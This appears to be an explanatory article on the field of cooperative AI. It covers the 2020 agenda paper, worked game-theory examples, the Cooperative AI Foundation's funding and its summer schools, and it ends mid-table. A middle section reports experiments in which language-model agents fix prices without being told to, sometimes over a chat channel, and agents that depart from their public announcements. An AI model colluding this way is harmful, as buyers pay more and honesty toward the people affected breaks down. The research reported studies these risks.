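# Entering cooperative AI research: the 2020 agenda paper "Open Problems in Cooperative AI", the summer school and other training

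## How cooperative AI was proposed as a field, 2019 to 2021

Cooperative AI is artificial intelligence research that tries to help individuals, human or machine, find ways to improve their joint welfare. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) gave that definition and argued for making such research a field. At the time, Allan Dafoe worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. His seven co-authors (Edward Hughes, Yoram Bachrach, Tantum Collins, Kevin McKee, Joel Leibo, Kate Larson and Thore Graepel) were all at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and Larson also held a post at the University of Waterloo in Canada. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that grew out of the proposal, now funds research in the field and trains people to enter it.

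### A lane change as a game

One of the paper's examples takes place in heavy traffic. Driver A wants to cross several lanes. Driver B might make room, but only if A commits to moving on rather than staying in B's lane. Both could gain if A kept moving, but B knows that once the gap is open, A may prefer to stay in it.

Researchers model such a situation as a game, which consists of the parties, the choices open to each, and each party's result, called its payoff, under every combination of choices. Suppose that a clean crossing also helps B a little, because the traffic around both cars eases.

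| | A moves along | A stays in B's lane |
|---|---|---|
| **B makes room** | A gets 1, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets −1 |
| **B keeps the gap closed** | A gets 0, B gets 0 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

If B makes room, A does better by staying (2 against 1). B foresees this and keeps the gap closed, so both drivers get nothing. This stalemate is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no party can gain by changing only its own choice. A clean crossing would give each driver 1, which would be a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Neither driver can bring it about alone. If A could give up the option of staying, say through a binding contract between the two cars' software, B would make room. Such commitment is one of four capabilities that Dafoe and colleagues want researchers to work on, along with understanding, communication and institutions.

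How far the parties' interests agree determines whether they have anything to cooperate about. Two drivers deciding which side of an empty road to use have a pure common interest, since whatever helps one helps the other. The interests of two chess players conflict completely. The lane change falls in the broad range between these extremes, because both drivers prefer a clean crossing to a stalemate, but A would like staying even more.

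### From a draft to a workshop

Dafoe and colleagues had a first draft of "Open Problems in Cooperative AI" in August 2019. In June 2020, some of them began circulating a statement of aims to possible co-organisers of a workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They published the statement that September. The workshop took place online on 12 December 2020, and the paper, which was written for it, is dated 15 December.

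The organisers came from well beyond DeepMind and included Dario Amodei, Vincent Conitzer, Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Sarit Kraus of Bar-Ilan University. In the call for papers, *Cooperative AI*, Graepel, Amodei and colleagues (2020) asked for work on topics including negotiation, commitment problems, trust, markets and team formation. Dafoe and Graepel presented the agenda, and James Fearon of Stanford University spoke on the difference between playing a game and designing one. Judging by their titles, though, three of the four short talks on accepted papers dealt with collaboration or assistance, where the parties want roughly the same thing. The programme seemed to have less on mixed motives, which the agenda paper singled out as needing more work.

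The paper's first footnote acknowledges that others were thinking along similar lines. It names *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, an agenda from the AI safety community that Andrew Critch and David Krueger published in June 2020. They begin with one person delegating to one AI system, question whether studying that case is enough, and work up to many people delegating to many systems. The footnote also names *Artificial Intelligence & Cooperation* (2020), which Bertino, Doshi-Velez and colleagues wrote for the Computing Community Consortium, a body that advises on American computing research. They recommended a federally funded programme on AI and cooperation, with more weight on how people and machines work together.

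### Too many contests

Dafoe and colleagues criticized machine learning for concentrating on situations where cooperation is impossible. The field's best-known multi-agent results came from backgammon, chess, Go, two-player poker and StarCraft, all two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss.

Researchers had good reasons to start with two-player zero-sum games. In such a game, a player can use linear programming to efficiently compute a strategy that guarantees the best worst-case result, and that strategy is also part of a Nash equilibrium. If there are several equilibria, it does not matter which one the opponent has in mind. Mixed-motive games lack these properties and raise problems of trust and commitment that never come up in chess, so a program that trains only on purely competitive games gets no practice in solving them.

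Pure conflict is rare even in the simplest case, where two players each choose between two options. Dafoe and colleagues consider this case using a classification by David Robinson and David Goforth. Each player can rank the four possible outcomes from best to worst in 24 ways, which gives 576 pairs of rankings. Swapping the labels on either player's options doesn't change the game, so dividing by four leaves 144 distinct games. Dafoe and colleagues write that the "overwhelming majority" of these contain some common interest. They don't give the number, but for any ranking by one player, just one ranking by the other reverses it completely, so only 24 of the 576 pairs, or 6 of the 144 games, are pure conflict. Pure conflict is rarer still with three players, because two of them can usually gain by combining, if only against the third.

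This count gives each kind of game equal weight, so it doesn't measure how often people or machines meet each kind. The designer of a spam filter, for example, faces something close to pure conflict every day. The authors believe that pure conflict is relatively rare in the real world, but they give no data to support this.

"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" includes data on what researchers study. It uses keywords such as "chess", "social dilemma" and "coalitional" to sort multi-agent papers roughly into common interest, mixed motives and conflict, then reports which of these papers were cited in four literatures. In machine learning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), about 10–15% of citations to multi-agent papers were to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics and 4% in other multi-agent research.

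A gap of that size probably reflects a real difference in attention. Still, the keywords may suit some literatures better than others, since AI papers on pure conflict tend to name the board game they study, while an economist may prove a theorem about the same structure without naming a game. Keywords also don't show what a cited paper is useful for. Dafoe and colleagues themselves mention counterfactual regret minimisation, which came out of poker research and later improved algorithms for mixed-motive settings. Even in machine learning, at least 85% of multi-agent citations went to work on something other than pure conflict. The analysis shows that machine learning cites pure conflict more than economics does, but citations can't establish what the right share would be.

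"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" notes that the imbalance in research was already shrinking by 2020, with new work on the cooperative card game Hanabi, alliances and tax policy. Kraus had argued for studying mixed motives in 1997. The paper adds a reason for urgency, which is that cooperation depends on inherited vocabularies, norms and protocols, so AI systems deployed early could lock everyone into poor ones.

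### Four dimensions and a bet

Dafoe and colleagues classify opportunities for cooperation, and research on them, along four dimensions. The first is the degree of common interest, and the second is whether the parties are people, machines, organisations or a mixture. Skill in cooperating with one kind of partner may not carry over to another. Self-driving cars that did well among themselves, for example, have struggled with human drivers who assert themselves by inching forward at a junction. Machines that deal only with each other may also exchange far more information, in a language that people find hard to interpret.

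The third dimension is the perspective that a researcher takes. A researcher taking an individual's perspective on the lane change would ask how A can make its promise believable. A social planner considers the whole road, and might ask what congestion charge would serve drivers best, or whether a navigation app could route drivers so that all are better off and none has a reason to ignore it.

Scope, the last of the four, differs from the others because it describes the research rather than the situation, and the paper's introduction lists "strategic context" in its place. It also needs the most explanation. The definition covers multi-agent systems, human-machine interaction, the design of markets and voting rules, and even translation software, so a sceptic could fairly ask what the new name adds. "Open Problems in Cooperative AI" answers that a field is a bet on which conversations will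 be productive, and notes that people learn little from hearing that biology is applied chemistry. The bet here is that researchers in these scattered areas would make more progress with a shared goal, a common theory and vocabulary, and regular contact with the economists, biologists and political scientists who have studied cooperation for decades. The name is part of the plan because "cooperative AI" tells people the purpose of the work, whereas "multi-agent AI" describes a technique.

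This account of how fields form is reasonable and has the merit of being testable. It is harder to reconcile with another of the authors' recommendations, that the term should have a technically precise scope so that it does not become a general word for good AI. More than five years later, the term still lacked that precision. The Cooperative AI Foundation wrote in its 2026 job advertisement, *Chief Executive Officer*, that even its "foundational understanding of what cooperative AI means" might need to evolve.

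### The line between cooperation and alignment

Cooperative AI is hardest to separate from AI alignment, the effort to give an AI system the preferences that its user or maker intends. Dafoe and colleagues call alignment a problem of vertical coordination between a principal, the person in charge, and a machine meant to serve that person. Cooperative AI mainly concerns horizontal coordination between several principals whose preferences all count. Alignment researchers try to shape a machine's preferences, whereas cooperative AI "takes the fundamental preferences of agents as given" and aims at good outcomes among those agents.

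The lane change shows why the two problems differ. Even if each car's software is perfectly aligned with its owner, the payoffs stay the same, so B still keeps the gap closed and both owners lose out.

But A's payoff of 2 in the table for staying in B's lane is fixed only if A's preferences are fixed, and a developer can change the preferences of a machine that learns. Suppose the developer trains A's software to dislike breaking a commitment, so that staying is now worth only 0.5 to it. A's best reply is then to move along, and B makes room if it knows about the training. The developer has solved a horizontal problem by changing a preference, a method the paper assigns to alignment.

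One can keep the distinction by holding only the owners' preferences fixed and treating the machine's as part of the design. A's owner would still like to take B's lane, but gets 1 instead of 0 by handing the driving to a machine that will not take it. This reading fits Dafoe and colleagues' scheme, since they list delegation as a commitment device. But the machine's preferences then no longer exactly match its owner's, and the owner is better off for the difference. What a machine should be aligned to therefore depends partly on whom it will meet, which makes the horizontal question part of the vertical one.

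Human preferences can be hard to determine. Bertino and colleagues give the example of a person who eats a candy bar while believing that they ought to go to the gym. A machine that learns only from behaviour will serve the wish for candy and miss the wish to exercise. Bertino and colleagues also ask whether automated decisions might change what people want over time.

The line separates reasonably well the question of whether a machine's goals match its owner's from the question of whether several owners with different goals can reach a good outcome. But it works badly for sorting research projects, and researchers have not kept to it. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) covers game theory for cooperative AI as a part of alignment, including work that alters a game's payoffs to produce Pareto improvements. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) treat both problems together in *Cooperation and Control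 in Delegation Games*; Lewis Hammond is the foundation's research director. Hadfield goes further in her talk *Alignment is social*, rejecting the idea that alignment means eliciting people's preferences and embedding them in a model, which is roughly the vertical picture. Hadfield, Leibo and colleagues also included a session on institutions and social dilemmas in their conference tutorial on alignment, *Cross Disciplinary Insights Into Alignment in Humans and Machines* (2024).

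### The Nature comment and the first money

On 4 May 2021 *Nature* published a four-page comment, "Cooperative AI: machines must learn to find common ground". Dafoe, Bachrach, Larson and Graepel wrote it with Hadfield and Horvitz, and all six had organised the workshop. The University of Waterloo's *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature about the need* (2021) summarises the comment's argument that AI assistants and recommendation algorithms deal with billions of people but understand little about them, and that cooperative intelligence is unlikely to emerge as a by-product of other AI research.

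Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher writing in a personal capacity, reviewed the comment in the Alignment Newsletter. He agreed with its goals but was less sure of its methods. The comment favoured multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several systems learn by interacting. Shah thought it might be better to take a large language model, already trained on a mass of text, and use human judgements to fine-tune it to be cooperative. This approach trains the model's preferences, and developers later made chat assistants in much the same way. Shah also expected a system more skilled at cooperating with humans to be easier to align, which again links cooperation and alignment, the two problems that the 2020 paper had tried to keep separate.

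The comment also announced the new charity. An archived early page of the Cooperative AI Foundation describes it as "forthcoming" and lists Dafoe, Horvitz, Hadfield, Amodei and Ruairi Donnelly as prospective trustees. A Swiss nonprofit committed $15 million. The nonprofit has since changed its name twice, so the same commitment can appear under three names. It began in 2019 as the Center for Emerging Risk Research and became Polaris Ventures in July 2022, according to the *Polaris Ventures* entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement. The forum's *Cooperative AI Foundation* entry, last edited in March 2025, gives its present name as Macroscopic Ventures. The Cooperative AI Foundation now credits the $15 million to Macroscopic Ventures. Jesse Clifton, one of Macroscopic's grantmaking officers, sits on the foundation's board.

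GovAI, Dafoe's former institute, says in its *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* that the paper "resulted in" the foundation. The dates fit, since the two are less than five months apart. But the same small group wrote the agenda, ran the workshop and supplied the first trustees, so the money is weak evidence that the proposal had convinced outsiders. The first major grant also went to someone close to this group. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcements* reports that the charity gave $500,000 to a new laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, led by Conitzer, to rework the foundations of game theory for advanced AI agents. The Swiss funder gave the laboratory another $3 million directly.

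## The open problems in the 2020 paper

Dafoe and colleagues sort the field's open problems by the four capabilities, which they introduce with small two-player games. In each table, Row's payoff comes first and Column's second.

### Understanding

Two researchers, Row and Column, are each choosing between problem C and problem D. Column prefers C. Row likes both problems equally but wants to work on the same one as Column.

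| | Column works on C | Column works on D |
|---|---|---|
| **Row works on C** | 1, 1 | −0.1, 0 |
| **Row works on D** | 0, 0.5 | 1, 0 |

Column does better with C whatever Row does, so the only equilibrium is for both to choose C, which also gives each of them their highest payoff. Row can still choose wrongly if it doesn't know Column's preferences. Let p be the probability Row assigns to Column choosing C. Row's expected payoff is p − 0.1(1 − p) from C and 1 − p from D, so Row should choose C only if p is above 1.1/2.1, or about 0.52. If Row thinks Column is equally likely to choose C or D, it picks D and gets 0, while Column gets 0.5 instead of 1.

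Here Row needs to learn only one fact, and Column has no reason to hide it. When interests conflict, people may misstate their preferences. Dafoe and colleagues also point out that reaching a cooperative arrangement is harder than keeping one going, because the parties have not yet seen the new arrangement work.

More understanding can even reduce cooperation. Suppose two players repeat a game in which each gains by defecting, and both know which round is the last. If they reason all the way back from that round, they defect from the start, while players who reason fewer steps may cooperate for a while. Something similar may be happening with AI agents built on large language models. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) cites a benchmark in which stronger reasoners defected more readily in games played only once.

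Researchers still lack a good measure of how well a model understands others. In a common test, the model reads about a boy, Maxi, whose chocolate someone moves while he is out, and must say where he will look for it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that passing is weak evidence of understanding, since the story and its answer are all over the internet and probably in the training data. *Belief Without Behavior* (2026) proposes a test that requires action, in which one agent knows which of two boxes holds money and must help or mislead another agent over ten rounds.

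### Communication

In the Stag Hunt, players can know each other's payoffs perfectly and still fail to cooperate.

| | Column hunts stag | Column hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Row hunts stag** | 1, 1 | −1.2, 0 |
| **Row hunts hare** | 0, −1.2 | 0, 0 |

Hunting hare is worth 0 for certain, and hunting stag is worth p − 1.2(1 − p) on average, where p is now the probability that the other player hunts stag. Stag is better only if p is above 1.2/2.2, or about 0.55. The game has one equilibrium where both players hunt stag and another where both hunt hare, and the players can't tell from the payoffs alone which to expect.

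Row can settle the matter by saying "stag". If Column believes it, Column's best reply is to hunt stag, which makes hunting stag best for Row too. Row gains nothing by lying, because hunting hare gives Row 0 whatever Column does.

The game of Chicken is less kind to talkers. Two drivers race towards each other, and each would like the other to swerve.

| | Column swerves | Column drives straight |
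|---|---|---|
| **Row swerves** | 1, 1 | 0.5, 1.5 |
| **Row drives straight** | 1.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

Even a driver who plans to swerve wants the other driver to expect "straight", so announcing "straight" carries no information. The other driver can also pretend not to have heard the announcement.

Dafoe and colleagues ask how machines could communicate honestly when their interests conflict. They suggest rules that make honesty advantageous, and cryptography that lets others use information for one narrow purpose while otherwise keeping it private. Other problems remain even when interests align. Delays, for instance, can be dangerous. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, diplomatic messages could take more than 12 hours to process.

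Recent experiments with language models fit the two games fairly well. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had four different models play a four-player Stag Hunt. Letting each send one word raised cooperation from 0% to 96.7%. They then tried a game in which players pay into a common pot and can punish each other. When the pot grew by a factor of 1.6, talk raised contributions from 48% to 71% but cut the average payoff from 184 to 128, because other agents exploited and punished those that signalled goodwill. With a factor of 4, contributions reached 100% and payoffs rose slightly.

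In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a public announcement and then let them act in private. The models departed from the announcement in 56.6% of scenarios. The experimenters wrote the announcements, so the figure doesn't measure how often models break their own promises. Some of the departures left the group no worse off.

### Commitment

A driver in Chicken can do better by committing than by talking. If Row visibly throws away the steering wheel, Column can only choose between 0.5 for swerving and 0 for crashing, so Column swerves and Row gets 1.5. If both throw away their wheels, they crash and both get 0.

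Dafoe and colleagues rightly present Row's commitment as a way to avert disaster, but it can leave Column worse off. Without commitment, the game has an equilibrium in which each driver swerves half the time. They crash one time in four, and each has an expected payoff of 0.75. Row's commitment raises the total from 1.5 to 2 but lowers Column's payoff to 0.5, so it is not a Pareto improvement over that equilibrium.

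The Prisoner's Dilemma calls for a different kind of commitment.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| **Row defects** | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, and better understanding or communication doesn't change that. It also doesn't help if Row commits to cooperating unconditionally, because Column then gets 1.5 by defecting. But if Row commits to making the same choice as Column, Column gets 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, so cooperation is its best reply.

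Row's promise in the Prisoner's Dilemma is unilateral, because Row needs nobody's consent, and conditional, because it depends on what Column does. Unilateral commitments are usually unconditional, as when a large firm adopts a technical standard and expects others to follow. Conditional commitments are more powerful but harder to construct, so most conditional commitments in society are probably multilateral. A contract, for example, binds only once several parties agree. A set of unilateral promises can have the same effect. Under the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, each participating American state promises its electoral votes to the winner of the national vote if enough other states do the same.

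A commitment can work by removing options or by attaching a penalty to them. Dafoe and colleagues list reputation, delegation to a trusted party, contracts and tamper-resistant hardware as possible ways to commit. They want researchers to develop languages for writing commitments, and algorithms that work out what a party should commit to and how others will respond.

If Row and Column are programs, they can read each other's code before acting, which gives Row one way to know what Column will do. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) defines a program equilibrium as a set of programs from which no player gains by switching its own program alone. The idea goes back to 2004, but according to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), the early constructions required the two programs' code to match exactly. In a 2013 tournament, analysing the opponent's code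 was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored that code. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) extends the theory to the more practical case where a program has only a belief about what the other program is.

### Institutions

Dafoe and colleagues use "institutions" to mean any conventions, norms or formal rules that structure behaviour in a group. An institution can make the same parties meet again. Suppose the Prisoner's Dilemma repeats without a known end, and each round counts for a fraction δ of the one before. Permanent cooperation is worth 1 + δ + δ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − δ). If a single defection makes the other player defect for ever, the defector gets 1.5 once and 0 afterwards. Cooperation is at least as good when 1/(1 − δ) ≥ 1.5, which means δ is at least one third.

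Dafoe and colleagues mistakenly give tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, as an example of a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Such an equilibrium requires each player's strategy to be a best reply after any history, including those the players would never reach by following their strategies. Two players using tit-for-tat are in a Nash equilibrium whenever δ is at least one third, but their threats to retaliate are usually not credible.

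Suppose Column defects once. Under tit-for-tat, Row retaliates while Column returns to cooperating, and the two then take turns defecting. Row's payoffs are 1.5, −0.5, 1.5, −0.5 and so on, which are worth (1.5 − 0.5δ)/(1 − δ²). If Row forgives instead, both go back to cooperating, which is worth 1/(1 − δ). Retaliation is at least as good only if δ is *at most* one third. At δ = 0.5, retaliation is worth 1.67 and forgiveness 2. So tit-for-tat is subgame-perfect only when δ is exactly one third.

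Permanent retaliation is subgame-perfect from one third upwards, because defecting is each player's best reply once both expect defection for ever. However, a single mistake then ends cooperation for good.

Other institutions change what people expect or what they gain:

- Norms attach informal penalties to bad behaviour, and Dafoe and colleagues ask how machines could learn them and apply them in new situations.
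- Voting rules combine preferences into a group decision. Kenneth Arrow proved that no non-dictatorial rule can meet a short list of reasonable conditions in general, so designers have to decide which to relax.
- Mechanism design, the study of rules that give self-interested people good incentives, can make honesty the best policy in some auctions. Machine learning may find better mechanisms, but people may not trust an election rule that they cannot understand.
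- Reputation gives people something to lose if they cheat a stranger.

*CoopEval* (2026) tests language-model agents under repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts. The agents propose the mediators and contracts and choose among the proposals by approval voting, so the experiment also covers a little institutional design. Dafoe and colleagues cite James Fearon's conjecture that "changing the game" in this way is the harder and more important kind of cooperation problem.

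### Three ways that cooperation can do harm

Cooperation can hurt people outside the group. Criminals can cooperate, and so can students who share answers in an exam. Sellers who cooperate on price are colluding, and their customers pay more.

A second danger is that the same skills can be used to coerce people. Understanding someone includes knowing their weaknesses, and a device that makes promises believable also makes threats believable. Column's position in Chicken shows how similar cooperation and coercion can be.

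Cooperation may also depend on coercion and competition, which makes it hard to teach machines to cooperate without also teaching them to coerce and compete. Contracts work partly because courts punish those who break them, and competition between groups has probably driven much of the cooperation within them.

Dafoe and colleagues nonetheless hypothesise that large gains in cooperative competence usually improve overall welfare if many parties share in them. They offer three arguments. First, cooperation by definition benefits those who cooperate, and harm to outsiders is only a secondary effect. Second, gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out, much as training both players at chess leaves the balance between them unchanged. Third, large cooperative structures seem to have fared better historically than small parasitic ones.

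### Price collusion between AI agents

Price collusion does not fit the claim that benefits to cooperators usually outweigh harm to outsiders. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) describes a simulated market with four sellers. Each earns 0.08 per period at competitive prices and 0.20 at the monopoly price, where joint profit is highest. Moving to the monopoly price therefore gains the sellers about 0.48 in total. By the standard consumer surplus formula for this kind of demand, buyers lose about 0.66, so the "secondary" effect on outsiders is larger than the sellers' gain.

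A cartel has much the same structure as the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. One seller in Lee's market can earn 0.34 by undercutting the other three, so the threat of a return to competitive prices deters it only if it cares enough about the future. The same calculation that gave a threshold of one third above gives a little over one half here.

Language models can set high prices without being asked to. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) told two models to maximise long-run profit and had them set prices for 300 periods with no way to communicate. Prices soon rose above the competitive level. When the researchers replaced a model's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars, it set even higher prices, so reasoning about avoiding price wars seems to be part of the cause. They later found similar results with GPT-5.2.

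How robust this collusion is depends on the market. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that two patient agents priced 22% above the competitive level. The markup fell to 10% when one agent was short-sighted and to 7% when one had less data. It rose to 36% with three patient agents but was 3% with five. A difference in model size barely mattered, since the larger model led and the smaller one followed.

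Lee tested cheap models from four providers. Four copies of Claude captured 79% of the possible gain from collusion, four copies of Gemini 72%, DeepSeek 24% and GPT none. Mixing models did not reliably reduce collusion. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that the way agents are deployed also affects prices. Agents that set a price every period after seeing the full price history could keep prices high against copies of themselves, while agents that worked from summaries and only occasionally updated a range of prices moved towards competitive pricing.

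High prices don't prove that the models are cooperating, though. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, copied a running market, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price, and watched whether its rival retaliated. Only one of nine prompted models in the pricing game punished the cut. Others kept prices high through crude rules, such as anchoring on the currency unit. Tran and Yu also trained a small model against a rival that cheated, and in four of nine training runs it learned a form of tit-for-tat that could enforce a cartel. Buyers pay the same whether high prices come from crude rules or from retaliation, but a regulator would need a different remedy in each case.

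These results don't refute the hypothesis, which concerns gains that many parties share. The simulations represent buyers with a demand formula, so buyers can't organise or bargain. But the experiments show that gains on one side of a market can leave people worse off overall, and sellers may well get capable agents before their customers do. The evidence on language models comes from simulations, though there is some from real markets for older pricing software. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations where margins rose after both local competitors adopted such software, but not when only one did.

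### Do coercive gains cancel out?

The chess argument holds only if both players improve by about the same amount. In late 2025 Anthropic had AI agents trade belongings for 69 of its employees, and in some runs it randomly assigned people either its strongest model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, or its smallest, Claude Haiku 4.5. *Project Deal* (2026) reports that an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, against a median price of $12. People rated the deals as equally fair whichever model represented them. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) also found that users of weaker agents lose money against stronger ones.

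These agents were bargaining rather than making threats, and a person with the weaker agent could still gain from a trade. But Dafoe and colleagues consider their argument strongest for skills that merely move wealth from one party to another, as happened here. If the losers don't notice, they have little reason to seek a better agent. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses remedies such as a basic agent for everyone, or credentials that let agents deal only with others of similar ability. It adds that agents could reduce other inequalities, especially the power of online platforms over their users. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) leaves open whether agents will concentrate power or spread opportunity.

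Equal gains can also be harmful. If both drivers in Chicken acquire a way to commit to driving straight and both use it, they crash. Dafoe and colleagues answer that destructive abilities often cancel out through deterrence, and cite the restraint of leaders with nuclear weapons. That is one historical case, and they call the Cuban Missile Crisis a near catastrophe in their own discussion of communication.

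The argument from history has a different weakness. Cells formed organisms and tribes formed states, but a structure can outcompete its rivals without being good for its members or neighbours. Competition between groups probably drove many of these transitions, so it is hard to separate the benefits of cooperation from the costs of conflict in the historical record.

Dafoe and colleagues also ask whether some capabilities favour cooperation over coercion. They suggest costless talk as a candidate, because an agent can ignore a channel that doesn't benefit it. *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents* describes a simulated market in which models from every major developer, acting as sellers, used an optional chat channel to fix prices. Being able to ignore a channel doesn't protect buyers who were never part of the conversation.

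Protecting outsiders therefore probably requires rules from outside the group, because telling the agents not to collude may not be enough. According to Lee, *Institutional AI* (2026) found that an external enforcement mechanism reduced collusion between language models choosing quantities to sell, while a ban in their prompts did not. In a game where sellers set prices instead, however, Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini did respond to instructions to avoid collusion.

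## The summer school, 2023 to 2026

Every summer since 2023, the Cooperative AI Foundation has taught these problems at a residential school lasting four or five days.

| Place | Dates | Participants | Student fee | Fee for working professionals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London | 16–19 July 2023 | about 50 | £249 | £499 |
| Santa Cruz, California | 19–23 June 2024 | 46 | $350 | $700 |
| Marlow, near London | 9–13 July 2025 | over 65 | £250 | £500 |
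| Toronto | 3–7 August 2026 | 45 | £275 | £550 |

The fee includes a hotel room and most meals. People whose institution or employer can't pay may ask the foundation to waive the fee, providing a letter of support from a supervisor or equivalent. In the first two years, anyone who also needed help with flights had to write and ask. Since 2025 the foundation has advertised bursaries for costs such as travel, visas and food.

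Many participants probably pay nothing. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* (2024), the charity's activities brought in £8,165 that year, while 46 fees at the student rate would have come to more than £12,000. The charity spent about £250,000 on events, including the summer school and a retreat for senior researchers.

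### From a grounding to an advanced programme

The London school was meant for beginners. Its aims were to increase the number of researchers and ground them in the fundamentals, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2023* (2023). Any adult with a basic knowledge of AI and its mathematics could apply. If too many applied, the foundation gave priority to people with the strongest evidence of interest, those already in graduate study or relevant work, and people from under-represented backgrounds. The speakers included Edward Hughes and Joel Leibo, who co-wrote the 2020 paper; Vincent Conitzer; and Noam Brown, who co-created the first programs to beat top professionals at no-limit poker.

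Hughes and Brown taught again at Santa Cruz, alongside Gillian Hadfield and Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist who studies reasoning about knowledge. Most participants had just started a PhD or hoped to start one soon. Applicants used a form, *Cooperative AI Summer School 2024*, to submit a CV and short answers on why they wanted to learn about the field and what they thought its most important challenges were.

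For the summer school in Marlow, the Cooperative AI Foundation added sociology and economics to the disciplines it named, and still promised "a firm grounding". The foundation's *Summer School 2025* lists five selection criteria, which also applied in 2024: potential for impact; motivation and engagement with cooperative AI; fit with the applicant's career stage; judgement about which challenges matter most; and contribution to the group.

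In 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation changed the school's purpose. Its *Summer School 2026* describes an advanced programme for people "already working in or studying cooperative AI". Before applying in full, candidates had to submit an expression of interest with one piece of writing from the past two years on cooperative AI or a closely related topic. A blog post or research proposal counted as much as a published paper, but the foundation did not accept work that appeared to be mainly AI-generated. It advised people with nothing to submit to take its online course first.

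The change extended an existing preference, since the foundation had told applicants in 2024 and 2025 that it would pick people "already working in or close to the field". The writing requirement still made entry harder for newcomers from other disciplines. A sociologist curious about AI could make a case with a good application in 2025, but a year later needed to have written something relevant. This seems to conflict with the foundation's wish for more social scientists, although an economist with a paper on auctions could presumably still qualify.

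### What the speakers taught in 2025 and 2026

Game theory was a large part of the teaching in both years. At Marlow, Conitzer explained how AI agents might cooperate in ways that people can't. Kate Larson, another author of the 2020 paper, taught the theory of coalitions, which is used to work out whether some members would do better by leaving to form their own group, and whether each member's share reflects what it contributed. In Toronto, Caspar Oesterheld of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, discussed games with several equilibria, where even capable agents may fail to settle on the same one. Marc Lanctot of Google DeepMind argued that researchers need to move beyond models of perfectly rational adversaries. One method he presented, Policy-Space Response Oracles, builds a population of strategies by repeatedly training a new one against a mixture of the old ones.

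Agents are hard to evaluate in this field because their results depend on other agents, which may be adapting at the same time. Michael Wellman of the University of Michigan showed at Marlow how a "meta-game" can help. Researchers treat each complete strategy as a single move, run the strategies against each other, and analyse the resulting table of payoffs like any small game. Cecilia Tilli, then at the foundation, distinguished what an agent can do from what it tends to do. In Toronto, Zhijing Jin asked why language-model agents sometimes fail to cooperate and how to test mechanisms that might help.

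Security was more prominent in 2025. Christian Schroeder de Witt of Oxford spoke about threats that arise or grow when agents interact. Nora Ammann, of the British research agency ARIA, discussed the risk that people gradually lose their part in decisions even without a sudden leap in AI. The Toronto programme had no talk mainly about security, although Lewis Hammond recommended research on detecting collusion. Noam Kolt of the Hebrew University spoke there about law, asking how designers might get AI agents to follow it and why very powerful agents would comply. Tan Zhi-Xuan of the National University of Singapore covered institutions that could support large-scale cooperation between people and AI.

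Both schools also covered AI as an aid to human deliberation. At Marlow, Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, described how a representative online deliberation had produced the idea of fighting fake adverts without censorship by slowing connections to the servers hosting them. Ariel Procaccia in 2025 and Nisarg Shah in 2026 presented ways for AI to write new proposals that suit a divided group better than any option on a fixed list. Shah's approach might also help AI agents with conflicting goals.

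Hammond spoke in both years about choosing research. In 2026 he told participants to consider how future AI capabilities might change which problems matter, and whether their work could backfire, for example by making threats or collusion easier.

Institutions received more attention than the 2020 paper's other three capabilities in both years. The game theory talks dealt with understanding and commitment. No talk was mainly about communication, though Jin covered it along with deception. Evaluation and security apply to all four capabilities, and probably gained importance because companies now deploy language-model agents that researchers can test and criminals can attack.

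### Safe Pareto improvements

One line of research Oesterheld recommended in Toronto aims to improve outcomes without predicting which equilibrium the agents will choose. A safe Pareto improvement does this by changing the agents' instructions so that every party ends up at least as well off as under the original instructions, no matter how the agents would have played.

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) illustrate the idea with two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert with oil under it. Each country lets an expert, Alice or Bob, decide whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. If only one country has an army, it gets a payoff of 5 and the other gets −5. Raising an army but making no demand is therefore better than either unarmed option, whatever the other side does. Alice and Bob will both raise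 armies, so they only have to decide whether to demand the desert.

Now suppose both countries forbid their experts to raise an army and tell them to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were as bad as war. Alice's payoff comes first in each pair.

| Choices | Real payoffs with armies | Real payoffs without armies | Payoffs the experts must act on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −5, −5 | 1, 1 | −5, −5 |
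| Only Alice demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
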